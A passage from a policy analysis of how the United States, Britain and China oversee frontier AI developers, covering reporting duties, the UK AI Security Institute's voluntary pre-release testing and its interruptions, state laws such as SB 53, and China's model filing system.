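Section 708 of the Act could also have made persuasion more effective. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements among companies for the national defence, and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits. A developer might refuse to delay alone because its rivals would gain, but might accept a pause that applied to its rivals too. Officials would still have needed every important company to agree.

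Officials have obtained at least one costly delay by persuasion, when OpenAI held back the broad launch of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move towards oversight through existing legal powers and informal coordination. But OpenAI's restricted launch came two weeks after the order to Anthropic, so it is poor evidence of what officials could have obtained by persuasion alone in 2023.

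### Two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a new chatbot on 1 July 2024. On 17 June its staff discover that the model can help with cyberattacks well enough for a moderately skilled person to break into company networks. The developer still wants to release it on 1 July.

If the developer is American and its model exceeds the reporting threshold, the government may know nothing about the test result on 17 June, because the company would have answered the January survey before it ran the test. Even if the quarterly rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 had already been in force, the next notice would have been due on 15 July, two weeks after the launch. The company could then have taken until 14 August to answer BIS's questions, by which time the public would have been using the model for 44 days.

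Officials might hear sooner, from the company or from an employee. They could then demand and inspect the test records, take sworn testimony, warn the agencies that protect government networks, and ask the company to wait. If it refused, they would have to try an export letter or another power that no court had approved for this purpose, with less than two weeks to prepare it.

The British government would depend on what the developer had chosen to share. The company does not have to tell AISI about its own result. If AISI already has the model, its quickest set of tests takes one to two weeks, so it might find the same danger just before the launch. It would report privately to the company, and ministers could call the chief executive to ask for a delay. A developer that cares about its reputation, or expects to need AISI's help again, might well agree. If the developer refused, AISI would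 have no lawful way to stop the launch. If AISI had never received the model, it could start testing only when the public got access on 1 July.

In China, the company would have submitted its finished chatbot long before 17 June, probably between February and the end of April, so the CAC would already have the self-assessment and the test accounts. But hacking is not among the 31 listed risks, and no published rule clearly requires the company to report a new result of this kind. Officials who asked mainly about politics could accept the filing on 28 June without learning of the danger.

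If Chinese regulators learned that a model was dangerous before accepting its filing, they could refuse the filing, and the company could not lawfully launch. After acceptance, their position would be somewhat weaker. They could inspect the service and require an explanation of its algorithms, but they would have to identify a violation to suspend it. A Chinese company would be unlikely to dispute the finding. Updates are the bigger gap, because the company might release a dangerous new version of a model already on file without a fresh review.

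Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after worrying preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI slowed the model's development and increased testing and security, as its own safety policy required. A White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release. No official had ordered the delay, and OpenAI made its decision before the government had to make one. OpenAI had first published its safety policy in 2023, the same year as the three governments' designs, and could have rewritten it without asking any of them.

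## Whether the arrangements lasted when companies or politics changed

The order containing the American reporting duty lasted 448 days, while Britain was still testing models by consent in November 2026, despite several failures. China's filing system has also lasted, although its legal basis is a set of "interim" measures that officials could replace without a legislative vote. These outcomes don't fit well with the usual argument for regulation. Its advocates usually say governments should put companies' safety promises into law because a company can drop a policy it wrote for itself, but has to obey a law even when its managers, finances or rivals change.

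### An order that ended in a day

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and dozens of Biden's other orders on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Congress does not vote on it, so the next president can withdraw it by signing another. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Order 14110, so developers had known for six months that the reporting duty might soon end.

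The reporting duty relied on the survey power in Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which outlasted the order. The duty was fragile because it depended entirely on the president's willingness to use that power. Trump could stop the reports without permission from Congress, and a successor could start new surveys under Section 705 the same way.

Biden's officials could have made the duty somewhat more durable by finishing the rule on quarterly reports. A final regulation normally stays in force until the agency withdraws it, even if the president revokes the order behind it. But the Commerce Department could have withdrawn its own rule or stopped sending out questionnaires. On 23 January Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. A finished rule might have lasted a few months longer. Trump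 would have had to persuade both houses of Congress to repeal a duty set by statute.

The voluntary American testing agreements survived the change of president, while the compulsory reporting duty ended. The new administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and kept it working with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies and the country were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. The companies presumably still wanted to know about their flaws, and the new administration cared about the security of American AI. The agreements also imposed no legal duty that a candidate could promise to abolish.

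### Reporting returns through the states

California brought back part of the reporting duty in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

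The state lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which government bodies can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for future policies. Supporters of the federal order made much the same argument in 2023.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a hundred times the maximum under the federal survey regulation. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large developers, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois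 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws restore only part of the information the federal government gave up. BIS would have heard about planned training runs and the locations of large computing clusters. State officials learn mostly about company policies and things that have already gone wrong, although California's summaries on internal use may give some warning before a release. The public learns more than it did under the federal duty, because companies must publish their frameworks, whereas section 705 kept most answers confidential.

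A governor cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but Congress could override all three state laws with a single statute. Federal officials have started asking for reports again. On 9 October 2026, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Unless Congress puts that demand into a statute, a later president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's reporting requirement.

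### Missed tests in 2024 and 2025

In April 2024, within six months of Bletchley, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give Britain's AISI access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, summarised these findings in its newsletter and pointed out that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving AISI time to test it first.

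Anthropic's Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". People at other companies worried that it could expose trade secrets or slow releases. AISI could answer these objections by working faster and keeping its findings secure, but it could do nothing about Meta's objection that an American company should only have to comply with American rules.

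Nobody had published a detailed agreement, so the companies could have replied that they had never promised such access. A commenter on the newsletter noticed that none of those quoted had said so, which suggests that they had agreed to something at Bletchley, even if only verbally. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI let the British and American institutes test the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Britain had passed no law in the meantime, so voluntary access can recover without one.

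Google, which had the best record in April 2024, was at the centre of the next dispute. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to say whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but took 22 days to publish even a short account of its safety tests. A fuller document on 28 April mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google eventually told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it.

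Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. One of its product directors had said in April that the model was an "experimental" release and that a safety report would come with the full launch. But Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which accused the company of breaking its promises and asked for a clearer definition of deployment.

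The request for a definition was sensible, because a company that decides for itself what counts as a release can keep to the wording of a promise while defeating its purpose. Under a statute, a regulator or court would decide what counts. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether Google had complied, the minister Feryal Clark could answer only that the government expected companies "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

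### Seventeen days in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI for testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The company offered the model only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, but Politico's account of Claude 3 appears to contradict that. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra that week.

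The reason for the difference became clearer after 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

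A senior official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). OpenAI had already put Astra through the American review by early September, which is consistent with that claim.

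Outsiders do not know whether the companies felt free to refuse. Most accounts describe a request, but *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes an order. The distinction may have mattered little to Anthropic, which had lost two products to an export order three months earlier.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. By then, 40 days had passed since the launch of Mythos 5.1. British testing resumed quickly, and by 10 November AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

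A seventeen-day interruption is short compared with the three years AISI has existed, but it is long enough for AISI to miss a model's launch. AISI could still test the public version afterwards, but it would learn less because the safeguards would be on. If Washington repeated the request whenever a model particularly worried it, AISI would lose access to the models it most needed to test.

A British law might not have prevented the interruption. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal would require companies to have their models tested before selling them in Britain, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to British customers. Such a law could have helped with the September models. Anthropic and OpenAI could have told the White House that they needed AISI's tests to sell in Britain, and American officials would have had to weigh those sales against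 their wish to go first. The officials might also have told the companies to launch in Britain later.

### The law Britain has not passed

Conservative and Labour governments have both promised binding rules. In 2024 Sunak's government said it planned "targeted, binding requirements" for frontier developers. Peter Kyle, who became Labour's technology secretary that July, said during the election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

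Ministers have found it easier to regulate the possible victims of an attack than AI developers. In October 2026 Narayan prepared to announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty of companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. A power company would have to tell the government if someone used AI to break into its network, but the model's developer would still have no duty to let AISI test the model. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government has struggled to agree on how far any wider rules should go. A Labour backbencher, Alex Sobel, proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but backbenchers' bills seldom become law without government support.

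On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's case against compulsory testing in a BBC interview. He said the risks would not disappear if Britain passed a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also warned that Britain could lose access to foreign models, and argued that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Officials were also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

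AISI lost access in September even though Britain had passed no such law, which weakens this argument. But the way access returned gives Reynolds some support. Narayan persuaded the White House privately within weeks, which might have been harder during a public quarrel over a British statute.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the parliamentary committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. Parliament therefore has little control over how OpenAI trains a model in the United States, but it can decide what OpenAI must do before selling that model to a British hospital.

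New York and Illinois each have far fewer people than Britain, and most of the developers they regulate have their headquarters elsewhere, yet both states have imposed duties on them. The comparison with Britain is imperfect because these states are part of the developers' home market. Their laws also mainly require documents, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, which may worry companies less than giving a government laboratory an unreleased model. Still, the two states' laws make it less plausible that even a light duty would drive the companies away.

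### Growth and routine in China

China's system has had no comparable interruption. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed the lighter local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice for September and October. In those two months, officials accepted 133 filings and 224 registrations. That is about 66 filings a month, up from about 16 a month in roughly the first year of the system, when the CAC accepted 190 models.

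Officials have also extended the procedure to new products. Three of the latest filings were for AI that runs on a phone, and one was for a service that imitates human interaction. The CAC tells operators to prominently display the name and number of the model they use, so a customer or rival can spot an unfiled service.

The totals overstate the regulator's leverage, however, because local governments subsidize filing. Qian found that Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its maximum reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The larger sum, about $715,000, is more than the $535,000 that the developer MiniMax reported spending on rented computing power to train its M1 model. Local officials cite the number of models as a sign of innovation, and five relatively rich provinces account for more than 80% of the models developed and deployed. Some companies have therefore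 probably filed products they would not otherwise have launched.

Those payments help the system last. Companies want the money and city governments want a higher count of filings, so both have a reason to defend the filing requirement even if they dislike the review. But the payments may also make the review less strict, since a provincial office that delays a filing now disappoints a local government as well as a company.

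The monthly rate has risen fourfold, so unless the CAC has many more testers or faster methods, it must be spending less time on each filing than in 2024. The review was still more than a formality in late 2025, when new models usually waited months for acceptance. The notice records only one filed service changing its details in September and October 2026, which adds to the evidence that updates get much less attention.

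Filing has probably become routine for most of the 1,245 services. That makes the system more durable, even without enthusiasm in Beijing, because provincial offices know the procedure and companies can plan around it. Routine filing is weaker evidence that the CAC could still insist on a difficult change to an important model.

China has also never had the kind of political change that ended the American system. The same party and leader have governed throughout, and nobody has taken office after promising to abolish the filing requirement. When officials came under pressure to help the industry grow, they promised a simpler procedure.

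### Law, interest and jurisdiction

Legal form matters mainly when someone in power wants to end an arrangement. Trump wanted to end the US reporting duty, and the executive order behind it gave it no protection. In Britain, AISI has no statute but has survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a later change of prime minister, because Conservative and Labour governments wanted to keep it. This political agreement has so far protected AISI about as well as a law would have, but the agreement could end at the next election.

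A company's own interest explains why British access failed in early 2024 and then recovered. Testing takes up a developer's time but gives it free help in finding faults. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, suggests that companies also share models partly to avoid strict American and British rules. If so, Reynolds may have weakened the voluntary system by defending it, because companies have less reason to cooperate once a minister has ruled out such rules. The American reporting duty offered developers much less in return, so few had a reason to defend it.

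Jurisdiction explains the interruption of September 2026, when the White House official gave almost the same reason that Meta had given two years earlier. AISI needs the consent of an American developer and, in practice, of the American government. The CAC does not have this problem with Chinese developers, because no foreign government has comparable power over them. But having a developer nearby does not guarantee access. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and AISI still did not get access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.

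A British statute could therefore require developers to accept testing before selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop the US government from objecting. The White House made its request despite the partnership between the American and British institutes. To protect its testers from another such request, Britain would need a firmer commitment from the US government itself.
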